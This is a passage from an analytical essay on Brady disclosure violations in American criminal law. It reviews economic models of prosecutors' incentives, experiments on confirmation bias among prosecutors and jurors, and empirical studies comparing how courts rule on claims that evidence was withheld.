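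The prosecutor withholds the major item under either rule, because her gain grows with the importance of the evidence while the penalty stays the same. Under the materiality rule, the penalty would have to exceed 625 to deter her. Her conscience may deter her more than the penalty does here, since evidence that strong could persuade her that the defendant is innocent, while a minor item probably would not.

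Even these figures overstate how well the system works if a court can find a Brady violation without anyone penalising the prosecutor personally. *Timing Brady* (Baer, 2015) describes most prosecutors as fairly insulated from liability.

Raising the penalty can also lower the chance that a court will impose it. Judges who do not want to free a guilty defendant may refuse to recognise a violation or call it harmless, according to *Sentence Reduction as a Remedy for Prosecutorial Misconduct*. A smaller remedy, such as a shorter sentence, might deter more if judges granted it more often.

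The strength of the rest of the case matters too. In *Harmless Error*, Posner and Landes (2000) used an economic model and a sample of more than 1,000 defendants who appealed federal convictions between 1996 and 1998. They concluded that courts are less likely to find an error harmful when the defendant would probably have been convicted anyway, and more likely to do so when the error was intentional. Deliberate withholding should therefore carry a higher risk of reversal, if someone can prove it was deliberate. However, their sample covers trial errors of all kinds, and ordinary appeals seldom uncover withheld evidence.

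Heavier penalties may not produce more disclosure. In Ronald Dye's model of company disclosure, higher damages for nondisclosure lead companies to disclose less, because investors who expect compensation become less cautious. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes this paradox and sets out a different model in which higher damages can lead a firm to disclose fully sooner. The parallel with criminal trials is loose, since a defendant cannot count on compensation for a wrongful conviction.

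### The same evidence, closer to trial

The condition above assumes that the prosecutor decides only once whether to disclose. Baer, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, argues that a prosecutor's decision depends on when she finds the evidence. Early in an investigation, she can drop a weak case and move to a better one. By the eve of trial, she has fewer alternatives and more to lose by disclosing it. Baer adds that the materiality test encourages delay, because a prosecutor can wait to see how the rest of the case develops before deciding whether an item is material.

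People also tend to give extra weight to immediate gains and losses, which psychologists call present bias. Take the moderate item under the stricter rule, where the gain from withholding is 25 and the expected penalty is 30. Suppose the prosecutor counts anything in the future at 70% of its value. Months before trial, both amounts lie in the future, so she compares 17.5 with 21 and plans to disclose. On the eve of trial, the gain is immediate but the penalty is still in the future, so she compares 25 with 21 and withholds the item.

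Baer's account is plausible and would explain how a well-intentioned prosecutor ends up withholding evidence, but it rests on general research about self-control rather than measurements of prosecutors.

### Bluffing before trial

Most American defendants plead guilty instead of going to trial. In *Reducing Unjust Convictions*, Daughety and Reinganum compare three regimes: no duty to disclose, a duty that applies only before trial, and a duty that runs from arrest. They assume that penalties are heavy enough to make prosecutors comply. If trial costs are small, the penalty must exceed the value of the conviction multiplied by (1 − q)/q, where q is the chance that an innocent defendant will find the evidence after being convicted. If q is 5%, the penalty must exceed 19 times the value of the conviction, even if every exoneration that warrants an investigation gets one.

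If the duty to disclose begins only shortly before trial, prosecutors can bluff during plea bargaining. A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is innocent makes the same plea offer as a colleague who has found no evidence of innocence. If the defendant accepts, she gets a conviction and faces no penalty. If he refuses, she drops the case. Innocent defendants who suspect a bluff are less willing to plead guilty, so prosecutors make lighter offers, which also benefit guilty defendants. If the duty begins at arrest, a prosecutor who knows that the defendant is innocent drops the case at once.

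Compared with no duty, neither a duty to disclose from arrest nor a duty to disclose before trial makes an innocent defendant more likely to be convicted or a guilty one less likely. If few of the people arrested are innocent, the innocent prefer the duty from arrest, while the guilty prefer the duty before trial. However, early disclosure requires more investigations and probably more trials. These results assume that prosecutors obey the rules.

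### Whether the duty can hurt the innocent

In *Why Pro-Defendant Criminal Procedure Might Hurt the Innocent* (2007), Garoupa and Rizzolli concluded that a prosecutor who must hand over whatever she finds may decide not to look for evidence. They developed the argument in *The Brady Rule May Hurt the Innocent* (2011).

In the 2007 model, the prosecutor can rely on the evidence the police gave her or spend resources to investigate further. Investigating reveals the truth, which makes a guilty defendant's conviction certain and an innocent defendant's less likely. Conviction of the innocent becomes less likely even if she hides what she finds, because some of it may leak out or her doubts may affect her performance in court. If she has a duty to disclose, investigating always saves an innocent defendant, so a prosecutor who only wants to win has less reason to investigate.

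A simplified example that ignores appeals shows how a disclosure duty can backfire. Of 100 defendants, 90 are guilty and ten are innocent. Without further investigation, the prosecutor convicts 80% of the guilty and half of the innocent, or 77 people. If she investigates and can hide what she finds, she convicts all 90 guilty defendants and three innocent ones. If she must disclose what she finds, she convicts only the 90 guilty defendants. The duty therefore reduces her gain from investigating from 16 convictions to 13.

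| Cost of investigating all 100 cases, measured in convictions | Innocent people convicted without the duty | Innocent people convicted with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |

The duty hurts the innocent only in the middle row, where it leads the prosecutor to stop investigating. It also helps the guilty there, because 18 of them now escape conviction. This result occurs only when the prosecutor's costs are between 13 and 16. The range is narrow because few defendants are innocent and an investigating prosecutor convicts only some of them. If prosecutors' costs were spread evenly between 0 and 30, the duty would reduce the average number of innocent people convicted from about 3.9 to 2.8. Garoupa and Rizzolli accept that innocent defendants lose on average only if very many prosecutors change their behaviour.

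The argument also depends on withheld evidence sometimes helping the defendant despite the prosecutor's efforts to hide it. If a prosecutor could keep it completely hidden, an innocent defendant would be no worse off with a prosecutor who never looked for it.

Garoupa and Rizzolli assume that the prosecutor in their model obeys the disclosure rule, though they acknowledge that she is an opportunist who will try someone who is probably innocent if the odds of winning are good. They also assume that the defendant does not search for evidence, because many defendants rely on public defenders or unpaid lawyers, who are usually reluctant to mount a costly, aggressive defence. A defendant who did search could offset some of the harm, but he would have to pay for it. They find that another American rule has the opposite effect. Because prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, they have more reason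 to investigate thoroughly before the first trial.

I think the strongest reply to Garoupa and Rizzolli is that much Brady evidence already exists when the prosecutor decides whether to investigate further. The police had taken Boblit's confession, and a detective had the Stoltzfus papers. *Brady* covers such material either way, so the duty can help an innocent defendant even if the prosecutor investigates no further. Garoupa and Rizzolli's argument applies better to new work, such as another laboratory test or a second interview with a doubtful witness. Daughety and Reinganum find that disclosure duties reduce unjust convictions, but this does not refute that argument, because they treat the chance that a prosecutor finds exculpatory evidence as fixed.

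### Prosecutors who do not calculate

In all these models, a prosecutor recognises favourable evidence and weighs the consequences of hiding it. The prosecutor in Newberry's case testified that she did not have to disclose the grand jury testimony because it incriminated him. If she believed that, a heavier penalty for withholding favourable evidence would not have led her to disclose it. Baer names self-interest, cognitive bias and dysfunctional bureaucracy as common explanations for nondisclosure.

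The larger gap in the models may be that they leave out bureaucratic failure. *Why Do Brady Violations Happen?*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, describes busy offices with poor records of witness statements and little time to review files. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Two New Law Review Articles Highlight Cause and Effect of Brady Violations* reports a study by the law professor McAward, which found that in 51% of successful Brady claims the evidence never reached the prosecutor handling the case. Some of those failures were wilful, so a calculation like the one above may describe a police officer better than a prosecutor. In the other cases, a threat of punishment would help only if it led someone to search the files and pass on what was there.

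## Experiments on how prosecutors and jurors treat contrary evidence

A prosecutor who searches her files carefully may still withhold favourable evidence because she does not see that it helps the defence. One possible reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out, believe and remember information that supports existing beliefs. Lawyers call it tunnel vision when police officers or prosecutors settle on one suspect and interpret the rest of the case accordingly. People are mostly unaware of doing either, and neither involves dishonesty.

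In *Improving prosecutorial decision making*, the law professor Alafair Burke thinks that even conscientious prosecutors can mistakenly withhold evidence because they reason as other people do. She objects to the usual assumption that prosecutors withhold it because they value convictions over justice. People look for evidence that would confirm a theory, overrate evidence that fits it, and often keep believing it after learning that the original grounds for it were false. They also adjust their beliefs to protect their view of themselves, which for prosecutors may include the belief that they do not charge innocent people.

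Burke illustrates the first habit with an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would disprove the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

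A prosecutor who reads a police file in this way will look for proof of guilt and may pass over a statement that points to someone else. If she notices it, she may find it unpersuasive, as Marshall warned, and decide it is not material.

### Prosecutors given new evidence

*Investigating Prosecutorial Tunnel Vision* (2021), a University of Alabama thesis, reports an experiment on working prosecutors whose results did not fit the theory of tunnel vision. The researcher recruited the prosecutors by email and showed them a fictional arrest report in a homicide case. They first said how guilty the suspect seemed. Each then received new evidence, chosen at random to be incriminating, exculpatory or ambiguous. They rated how credible and incriminating it was, decided how to proceed with the case and gave a final opinion on guilt.

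The prosecutors based their decisions on their assessment of the new evidence, and that assessment was independent of their first impressions of the suspect. The researcher had expected those impressions to influence the assessment and, through it, the decisions.

This is evidence against the idea that any early suspicion distorts a prosecutor's later judgment. It is weaker evidence about prosecutors who have already charged someone, because forming an impression from an arrest report is only a slight commitment. Prosecutors who volunteer for a study of their own judgment may also be more careful than usual, and an experiment can easily miss a small bias.

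Swedish research suggests that charging a suspect affects how prosecutors treat evidence. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil’s advocate to crime fighter*, gave 40 Swedish prosecutors eight scenarios. In some, the prosecutors decided whether to arrest the suspect, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated how much they trusted the suspect's statement and how strong they found new, ambiguous evidence, and decided whether to prosecute and what further investigation to order.

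Before charging, the prosecutors could argue against their own case and were reasonably balanced when deciding whether to prosecute. After charging, they leaned more towards confirming guilt. Sixty law and psychology students who did the same task leaned towards confirming the guilt of arrested suspects throughout. Professional training or experience may therefore protect prosecutors from this bias early in a case, though students and prosecutors differ in many other ways. The later shift matters for disclosure because American prosecutors make many of their disclosure decisions after filing charges.

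Other evidence on professionals is less favourable to them. A 2010 study by the psychologist Eric Rassin found that police officers, prosecutors and judges tended to give more credit to evidence that fitted a theory of guilt. Ask and colleagues (2008) showed police recruits a witness identification made from ten metres away. Recruits whose theory it contradicted thought the distance made it unreliable, while those whose theory it supported thought anyone could recognise a person from that distance.

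### Naming a suspect and taking a side

O'Brien and Ellsworth studied what happens after someone names a suspect. In their experiment, as described in *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, people read a police file on a murder and said halfway through who they thought had committed it. Nearly all named the obvious suspect. They still tended to suspect that person after a stronger suspect appeared in the second half of the file.

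O'Brien later used a similar file to test whether the need to persuade others makes the bias worse. The early evidence pointed to a man named Briggs, whom the victim had fired. He had no alibi, and a shop clerk had hesitantly identified him as a customer near the scene. Later reports put the shooting an hour after the police had first thought, which made the clerk's identification less relevant. They also showed that the victim's nephew gambled and stood to inherit half of a large fortune.

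O'Brien told some of the 123 students in her first experiment that they would have to record an argument to persuade a jury. These students interpreted ambiguous evidence as more consistent with Briggs's guilt than the other students did, and were more inclined to want the police to pursue leads about him. In a second experiment with 96 paid participants, she found the same pattern on fewer measures. Prosecutors also have to persuade juries, so the result may apply to them, but most of the people O'Brien tested were in their late teens or early twenties and had no legal training.

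People who become prosecutors may already be more inclined to believe in guilt. Simon, Stenstrom and Read controlled for this by assigning roles at random in experiments with 300 people of varied ages, education and political beliefs, according to the USC Gould School of Law. Participants investigated a fictitious case for their assigned side, which let the researchers compare American-style investigations with systems in which a magistrate investigates for the court.

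Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, tested whether people can set aside an advocate's role. Participants prepared a pleading as prosecutor or defence counsel, then had to forget the role and predict how a neutral court would rule, with a substantial payment for a correct prediction. They still tended to predict a ruling for the side they had argued. Telling them that the prediction was meant to prepare for plea bargaining did not remove the bias. *Role Induced Bias in Court* explains the bias as a by-product of building a coherent story, which people do mainly by playing down whatever does not fit.

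This task is similar to one that prosecutors must perform under *Bagley*, estimating how a court would regard evidence that damages their own case. If a few minutes in an invented role can bias such a prediction, months of preparing a real prosecution probably can too.

The same bias should affect defence lawyers. Balisacan (2018), in *Going Beyond the "biased Prosecutor" Account*, argues that a defence lawyer reading the prosecutor's file may overestimate an item's value and see a Brady violation where there is none. When a prosecutor and a defence lawyer disagree about whether an item is material, both may therefore be sincere but misjudge its value.

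The experiments support Burke most strongly when people have already committed themselves by naming a suspect, filing a charge or arguing for a side. They give less support to the idea that a prosecutor is biased from the moment she opens a file.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

Burke's proposals include having prosecutors switch sides and argue the defence case, and asking colleagues for a second opinion. O'Brien and Ellsworth tested something like the first proposal. People who had named a suspect showed less bias after explaining how he might be innocent, and on several measures they did no worse than people who had never named a suspect. Asking for two alternative suspects did not help, probably because people can list other names without questioning the case against the first suspect.

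A prosecutor could do this exercise in a few minutes by writing down the best defence she can think of and then rereading the file for anything that supports it. But none of O'Brien's participants had argued for one side professionally, and Engel and Glockner's results suggest that people find it hard to drop a role.

O'Brien told one group that she would compare their investigative decisions with an expert's recommended procedures, but they did no better than people who were not told this. She suspected that they had not felt accountable or did not know what good procedure was, so the experiment is a poor test of serious audits in a prosecutor's office.

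Lidén and colleagues examined whether changing prosecutors between arrest and the decision to charge reduces one-sidedness. Their findings suggest that this may be too early, because the prosecutors became one-sided only after charging. Lidén (2019), in *‘Guilty, no doubt’*, applied the same idea to 64 Swedish judges, comparing those who had decided on a defendant's detention themselves with those who learned of someone else's decision. She also tested whether a more structured way of evaluating evidence would help.

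A prosecutor brought in to review a case can still be influenced by the first prosecutor's theory. In a 2007 experiment, Kerstholt and Eikelboom asked independent crime analysts to review an investigation, and those who knew the team's working theory were influenced by it. It would be safer to give the reviewer the file without the first prosecutor's summary.

Police forces in the Netherlands appointed devil's advocates in real investigations after a notorious wrongful conviction. Investigators told researchers that the advice was generally sound but seldom changed the course of a case. No one could say whether the programme had prevented any wrongful convictions.

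### Jurors who learn about a deal

Disclosure helps a defendant at trial only if someone acts on the evidence. In *Giglio*, the Supreme Court assumed that jurors who knew about a witness's deal might trust him less. In *Incentives, Lies, and Disclosure*, Robertson and Winkelman tested how witnesses and jurors respond to such deals. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,000 people, whom they recruited online and paid $1.25 each.

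In the first experiment, 440 people imagined that they were in jail on a minor felony charge and that a prosecutor wanted them to testify that another inmate had confessed to murder. When there had been no confession, 7% agreed to lie for a shorter sentence, and the total rose to 20% as the offers improved to full immunity plus a few thousand dollars a month. When the confession was real, 94% eventually agreed to testify. If each inmate had a 20% chance of lying, a prosecutor who approached a dozen would have a 93% chance of finding at least one willing to lie.

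The second experiment used a bribery case modelled on the prosecution of a former Alabama governor. The 209 participants each played an aide who knew the government's theory was false, and 55% eventually agreed to support it under oath. Reminding them that the jury would hear about the deal made almost no difference, with 54% willing to lie after the reminder and 56% without it.

For the third, Robertson and Winkelman used the same case and assigned 351 people to play either witnesses or jurors. Some witnesses could get immunity only by supporting the government's theory, while others had it whatever they said. The jurors learned which kind of deal the witness had, except for one group that decided the case without her testimony.

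| Witness's position | Witnesses willing to lie | Jurors voting to convict |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity only for helpful testimony | 51% | 44% |
| Immunity whatever she said | 28% | 50% |
| Did not testify | Not applicable | 25% |

The condition attached to the deal had a large effect on witnesses but no statistically detectable effect on jurors. Yet jurors who had heard the witness with the conditional deal estimated, after voting, that 40% of people in her position would lie if the defendant were innocent. Robertson and Winkelman suggest that jurors, like people in general, give too little weight to circumstances when they judge why someone said something.

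These figures do not measure the effect of disclosing a deal, because both groups of jurors who heard the witness knew she had immunity. To measure the effect of a Brady violation, the researchers would have needed a third group that heard the same testimony but did not know about the deal. Robertson and Winkelman acknowledge that they cannot rule out a modest effect. If the five groups in the third experiment were about equal in size, each had about 70 people, and the margin of error on the six-point difference between jurors would be roughly 17 points either way.

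It is also unclear how large the difference should have been. Suppose a juror is 60% sure of guilt before hearing the witness, and 94% of witnesses would give this testimony if it were true. If 51% would also give it if it were false, hearing it should raise her confidence to about 73%. If only 28% would, her confidence should rise to about 83%. So a sensible juror would give some weight even to the witness with the conditional deal. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a ten-point gap.

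Earlier mock-jury studies tested disclosure more directly. Robertson and Winkelman cite one by Neuschatz and colleagues in which telling jurors about a witness's incentive did not affect their verdicts. In another, by Maeder and Pica, incentives affected verdicts, but jurors did not adjust for the size of the incentive. If jurors usually react this weakly, many undisclosed deals would fail the *Bagley* test. A deal can still matter greatly, however, when the witness has denied it under oath, as in *Giglio*.

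The most promising remedy in these experiments was changing the deal offered to witnesses rather than changing disclosure. Immunity that did not depend on what the witness said cut the share willing to lie from 51% to 28%. Robertson and Winkelman propose that a senior official should decide on immunity knowing that the testimony is relevant but not which side it favours. Prosecutors may resist granting immunity for testimony that could lose them the case.

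### From short case files to real ones

All these experiments used vignettes, which are invented or simplified cases. Vignette experiments are good at isolating causes, because people randomly given different versions should otherwise be alike on average. They are much less reliable for estimating how often something happens in practice.

People also tend to overestimate how well they will behave. Robertson and Winkelman cite a study in which 90% of participants said they would vote in a presidential election, but only 66% did. They therefore think their experiments understate how often real witnesses would lie. Similarly, a prosecutor who knows that researchers are studying her fairness may give exculpatory evidence more attention than she would on a busy workday.

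The evidence is mixed on whether mock jurors decide cases as real jurors do. One review found that using more realistic materials or more representative participants made little difference to the results. But when Breau and Brook compared disciplinary hearings that jurors knew were mock with identical hearings they believed were real, the verdicts in the mock hearings did not predict those in the others. Robertson and Winkelman's jurors also voted alone after reading for about nine minutes, whereas real jurors hear the witness and deliberate together.

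The larger problem in applying these experiments to disclosure is that researchers gave participants the contrary evidence and asked them to assess it. A prosecutor may have to find it among hundreds of pages and then decide whether to give it to the defense. A prosecutor could rate an item fairly in an experiment and still withhold it in practice, or underrate it and disclose it anyway because her office discloses everything.

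NACDL published interviews with 35 current and former state prosecutors in seven offices that help to fill this gap, though the sample was small and not random. In one office, prosecutors had not disclosed that a robbery victim was drunk when identifying the robber, because they thought this had no bearing on whether the defendant did it. This is the kind of error Burke describes. Another prosecutor asked why, if the defendant was guilty, she should help the defence discredit her witness before she had to. She recognised that the evidence was favourable to the defence, but her certainty about his guilt gave her a reason to delay disclosing it.

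The interviewers concluded that office culture, office policy and prosecutors' own professional values influenced disclosure more than the law did. A former prosecutor recalled that trainers told new staff to disclose anything debatable. In practice, supervisors never told them to withhold evidence, but closely scrutinised anyone who disclosed it before the last moment.

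## What court rulings show

Court rulings deal with real prosecutions, so researchers can learn things from them that they cannot learn from experiments and interviews. A judge who decides a Brady claim often describes what the state withheld, how the defence found it and whether it mattered. Several research teams have each read hundreds of these rulings and recorded the same facts about each one. In every sample, most claims fail. The studies differ widely on how often defendants win once it is clear that the state withheld favourable information.

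### Three samples of rulings

Bibas examined 210 Brady and Giglio cases that courts decided in 2004. Almost 12% of the claims succeeded, according to Garrett and Gershowitz. Giglio claims, which concern impeachment evidence, succeeded more often, in 13 of 63 cases (21%). That leaves about 12 successes in the other 147 cases (8%). Bibas concluded that most Brady material is ambiguous enough for a prosecutor to overlook easily.

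*Material Indifference* (Ridolfi, Joslyn and Fries, 2014), a joint project of NACDL, the defence lawyers' association, and Santa Clara University's law school, covers only federal courts. It uses a random sample of 1,497 decisions, drawn from more than 5,000 that mentioned *Brady v. Maryland* between August 2007 and July 2012. In 877 of the sampled decisions, the court never ruled on the merits of a Brady claim. In the other 620, courts found 22 violations and rejected the remaining claims because they held that the state had not withheld the evidence (292 decisions), that it was not favourable (98) or that it was not material (208).

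By the researchers' own count, prosecutors never disclosed favourable evidence in 145 of the decisions, and the defence won 21 of those. In another 65, prosecutors disclosed it late, mostly during the trial, and the defence won only one.

Prosecutors disclosed evidence late or not at all in 31 of 59 death penalty decisions (53%), compared with 34% of decisions in the whole sample. Courts also found the evidence immaterial in nearly two-thirds of the death penalty decisions, compared with a third overall. Ridolfi and colleagues suggest that capital trials involve more evidence, so a missing item is more likely to look redundant. Lawyers for prisoners facing execution may also search the files more thoroughly and so find more withheld evidence.

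*The Brady Database*, by Garrett, Gershowitz and Teitcher, also covers state courts. The researchers searched Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions, under its editors' heading for prosecutors' duty to disclose information, and found 1,340 cases from 2015 to 2019. They removed cases that did not discuss *Brady* or did not involve a challenge to nondisclosure, which left 808. Courts found violations in 81 of these, or 10%, and petitioners waited an average of ten years for relief.

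State courts granted relief more often than federal courts, often on direct appeal, although the researchers had expected most successes to come in habeas corpus. The successful direct appeals probably concerned evidence that surfaced early enough for the defence to raise it with the trial judge. Federal prosecutors committed a disproportionate share of the violations, though this may be partly due to the database, because state post-conviction rulings often go unpublished.

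### Why one study found 14% and another 44%

In the study by Ridolfi and colleagues, defendants won 21 (14%) of the 145 cases in which prosecutors never disclosed favourable evidence. The figure from the Brady Database is much higher, at 44%. Garrett and Gershowitz re-examined the database and found 110 rulings in which the court accepted that prosecutors had withheld favourable evidence but held it immaterial. They excluded seven in which the defence had received the evidence late but in time to use it at trial. Adding the remaining 103 to the 81 violations gives 184 rulings, of which defendants won 81.

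Much of the gap comes from who decided that the evidence was favourable. Many judges skip that question when they think the evidence would not have changed the verdict, because they can reject the claim on that ground alone. Where a court had not decided, Ridolfi and colleagues read the facts and decided themselves. Of their 210 decisions involving withheld or late evidence, the court used the word "favorable" in 45 and acknowledged the evidence's value in other words in 80. The researchers classified the other 85.

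| Study | Rulings counted | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridolfi and colleagues | All rulings on the merits | 22 of 620 | 4% |
| | Favourable evidence withheld or late | 22 of 210 | 10% |
| | Favourable evidence never disclosed | 21 of 145 | 14% |
| | Withheld or late, and the court acknowledged its value | 22 of 125 | 18% |
| | Withheld or late, and the court called it "favorable" | 22 of 45 | 49% |
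| Garrett and colleagues | All rulings | 81 of 808 | 10% |
| | Court treated the withheld evidence as favourable | 81 of 184 | 44% |

The success rate in the 2014 study rises from 10% to 49% if one counts only the decisions in which the court used the word "favourable". This count includes every successful claim, because a court that finds a violation has to accept that the evidence was favourable, but it omits losing claims in which the judge ruled on materiality without first deciding that question. The 44% figure probably overstates defendants' chances for the same reason.

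A prosecutor might have disputed some of the classifications behind the 14% figure, because NACDL represents defence lawyers and the outside practitioners who checked 250 of the decisions were also defence lawyers. But the examples are hard to dispute. In *Stevenson v. Yates*, a witness testified that the driver of a truck had driven straight at the victim, and the driver was convicted of aiding a murder. The same witness said on a police recording, which the defence received only after the trial, that the driver seemed to want to turn off and leave. The court found the recording immaterial without saying whether it was favourable to the defence.

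The definition of "favourable" cannot explain the whole gap, because the overall success rates, which do not depend on it, also differ (4% and 10%). Ridolfi and colleagues studied cases that were harder for defendants to win. Habeas petitions made up 73% of their decisions, and in 54% the petitioner had no lawyer. Seventy per cent of the cases began in state courts, whose rulings federal judges must often defer to. The Brady Database includes state courts, which ruled for defendants more often. It is also limited to rulings that Westlaw's editors indexed under disclosure, which may have excluded cases that mention *Brady* only in passing.

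The two teams nonetheless found withheld favourable evidence in almost the same share of the rulings they studied, 145 of 620 and 184 of 808, or about 23% each. This is probably a coincidence, because Ridolfi and colleagues used a broader definition but their sample seems to have contained weaker claims.

### Who withheld the evidence, and whether they meant to

*Understanding Brady Violations* (McAward, 2025) is the largest collection of Brady violations found by courts, with 386 from 2004 to 2022. It excludes claims that failed. Of the violations, 49% occurred in homicide cases.

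The Death Penalty Information Center reports that a prosecutor acting alone suppressed the evidence in 49% of the cases and that law enforcement officers were responsible in 31%. McAward classified 66% of the prosecutors' violations as bad faith (74% in homicide cases), compared with 57% of those by law enforcement. She told The Observer that in most cases the government had understood that the evidence could help show innocence and had deliberately hidden it (*Notre Dame professor leads largest ever research on prosecutorial misconduct*, 2025).

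If the 66% applies to prosecutors who acted alone, their bad-faith violations make up about 32% of the total, and those of law enforcement another 18%. The figures do not cover the remaining fifth of the cases, so the overall bad-faith share could be roughly 50% to 70%. Either way, a large minority of violations were honest mistakes. McAward argues that preventing those mistakes may achieve more than focusing on punishment, especially outside homicide cases.

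Counts of bad faith based on rulings are uncertain because researchers can classify only the facts that the judge chose to include. Some judges describe a prosecutor's lie in detail, while others report only that a document never reached the defence.

Counting violations also leaves out deliberate concealment that a court considered immaterial. Garrett and Gershowitz describe a federal racketeering case, *United States v. Garcia* (2015), in which prosecutors disclosed a cooperating witness's plea agreement but not everything else they had told him. One prosecutor had told him that the government would seek a sentence below the guideline figure of 30 years, and had encouraged him to help a state investigation, saying that this would count in his favour too. When the defence found out and asked for a new trial, the prosecutor told the court that the witness had been offered nothing for his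 help in the state case, but later conceded that this was untrue. The appeals court still found no Brady violation, because the jurors knew about the plea deal and the defence had already attacked the witness vigorously.

Innocent failures to disclose can also go uncounted when a court finds the evidence immaterial. In *United States v. Dones-Vargas* (2019), local police had paid a drug defendant's former girlfriend $400 for information, some of it about him. The federal prosecutors who called her as a witness did not know about the payments. Five other witnesses described drug dealings with the defendant, and he had admitted dealing, so the court reasonably held the payments immaterial. As Garrett and Gershowitz point out, the ruling gave the police little reason to start reporting such payments to prosecutors.

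Most of the violations in McAward's study came from a small number of states. Prosecutors there may break the rule more often, but courts will also find more violations in a state that has more prosecutions, better-funded lawyers for prisoners or judges more willing to grant relief. A state with no recorded violations might have careful prosecutors, or nobody may have looked for violations there.

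The concentration in homicide cases is also ambiguous. Violations may be more common in these cases, because prosecutors are under more pressure to win a murder trial and a murder investigation produces more records that can be lost. Violations may also be more likely to be discovered, because long sentences give evidence time to surface. If relief takes ten years on average, a burglar serving two years has little reason to pursue a claim.

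McAward found no quantitative evidence of the "epidemic of *Brady* violations abroad in the land" that the federal appeals judge Alex Kozinski described in 2013. The 386 violations she counted over 18 years come to about 21 a year, in a country whose courts convict hundreds of thousands of people of felonies annually. She also found that the harm to each defendant was severe. On average, these defendants spent longer in prison than people who were later exonerated.

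### How judges explain a finding of immateriality

The 103 rulings that Garrett and Gershowitz read were almost evenly divided between state and federal courts. The judges stated the materiality test correctly in 93 rulings and did not state it in nine. A Missouri appeals court was the only one to get it wrong. It rejected a claim because it could not say "with certainty" that the evidence would have made a difference.

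Garrett and Gershowitz were more concerned with how judges applied the test. In what they call evidence-based reasoning, a judge considers what the withheld evidence would have added to the defence and how it would have affected the rest of the case. In guilt-based reasoning, the judge decides from the evidence the jury heard that the defendant was plainly guilty and ends the analysis there. Harry Edwards, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, had criticised guilt-based reasoning in a 1995 article on harmless errors.

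*People v. Pettie* (2017), an attempted murder case from California, has been cited as an example of evidence-based reasoning. The prosecution called the victim's mother at the last minute and did not check for or disclose her misdemeanour convictions. The appeals court accepted that the defence could have used the convictions to attack her credibility. She had backed up some of what the victim told the police, but the court concluded that the convictions were immaterial because she was a secondary witness and they were decades old.

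*Hill v. Wetzel* (2016), a federal habeas case from Pennsylvania, involved a woman with bipolar disorder and a cognitive impairment who had confessed in a double murder case. No fingerprints, hair or DNA linked Hill to the crimes. Police files that the defence had not seen contained neighbours' statements that contradicted the prosecution's account of when one victim died. The files also held documents supporting Hill's first account to police, that someone else had committed the second murder.

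The court described this evidence as "clearly exculpatory". On materiality, however, it pointed to her confession and cited a psychologist's work on how persuasive confessions are, without discussing any of the withheld documents. The documents' main value to the defence was that they gave jurors a reason to doubt the confession, so the strength of the confession could not settle whether the documents were material.

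| Reasoning | Rulings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based only | 55 | 53% |
| Evidence-based and guilt-based | 38 | 37% |
| Guilt-based only | 7 | 7% |
| Conclusion with no real reasoning | 4 | 4% |

One ruling appears in two rows because the court treated different items of evidence differently.

Garrett and Gershowitz are too harsh in concluding that about 40% of the rulings improperly used guilt-based reasoning. Their figure includes the 38 rulings in which the judge also considered the withheld evidence, and a judge cannot apply the test without looking at the rest of the case. Even the court in *Pettie* remarked that the prosecution could have proved every charge without the mother's testimony. On its own, that remark would be guilt-based, and *Kyles* rejects a test based only on whether enough evidence remains to convict. The clearest failures are the 11 rulings in the last two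 rows, about one in nine.

The two professors thought that courts had reached reasonable results in the great majority of the 103 cases, but they acknowledged that they had not read the trial transcripts or the defendants' briefs. This makes their assessment less reassuring, since judges naturally emphasise in their opinions the facts that support the result. Garrett's earlier research found that judges had sometimes called the evidence of guilt overwhelming in cases where DNA later exonerated the defendant.

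### Why so many of the losing claims concern witnesses

In June 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to overturn a 1995 murder conviction even though the prosecution had withheld impeachment evidence against two witnesses. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says Exculpatory Info Can't Undo Murder Conviction*, the court held that the prisoner had not shown that the evidence would likely have changed the outcome.

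His case fits a common pattern. In 79 of the 103 rulings that Garrett and Gershowitz studied (77%), the withheld evidence was purely impeachment. Exculpatory evidence featured in 23% of these rulings but in 53% of those that found a violation. They conclude that courts are sceptical of impeachment evidence, but their figures for all 808 cases suggest less scepticism than this comparison implies.

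| Type of evidence | Violation | Favourable but not material | Rejected on other grounds or without a finding that it was favourable | Success among all claims | Success where the court treated it as favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exculpatory only | 28 | 13 | 125 | 17% | 68% |
| Impeachment only | 39 | 79 | 132 | 16% | 33% |
| Both | 15 | 11 | 23 | 31% | 58% |

Claims about exculpatory evidence and claims about impeachment evidence succeeded at nearly the same rate, 17% and 16%. The rates differ greatly only in the last column, which leaves out claims that courts rejected without treating the evidence as favourable. Courts treated the evidence as favourable in few of the failed exculpatory claims. For example, a prisoner may say that a police report points to another suspect, and the court may find that it does not. It is much harder to deny that a witness's fraud conviction is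 favourable to the defence, so a judge who wants to reject that claim will usually have to find the conviction immaterial.

Brady claims based on strong exculpatory evidence also tend to succeed, so a sample of losing claims contains few of them. Garrett and Gershowitz make this point about confessions and forensic evidence, which were rare among the 103 rulings.

Another reason is that the jury has often heard similar evidence. In *Rivera v. State* (2015), a Florida case, the prosecution had not disclosed a plea offer made to a witness or documents about his possible work as an informant. But the jurors knew that the witness had 23 felony convictions, had made a plea deal for a seven-year sentence and hoped to benefit from testifying. The undisclosed material probably would not have damaged his credibility much further.

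Courts can be too quick to dismiss undisclosed evidence as immaterial because the defense had already challenged the witness on the same subject. Rodney Lincoln's conviction for manslaughter and assault in Missouri depended on a seven-year-old girl who first told the police that the attacker was called Bill. Much later, Lincoln obtained records of interviews and role-playing sessions suggesting that adults had coached her extensively. In *Lincoln v. Cassady* (2016), an appeals court held that the records were immaterial because his lawyer had already questioned her about the change in her story. But the jurors had not heard the evidence of coaching, which could have explained why her story changed.

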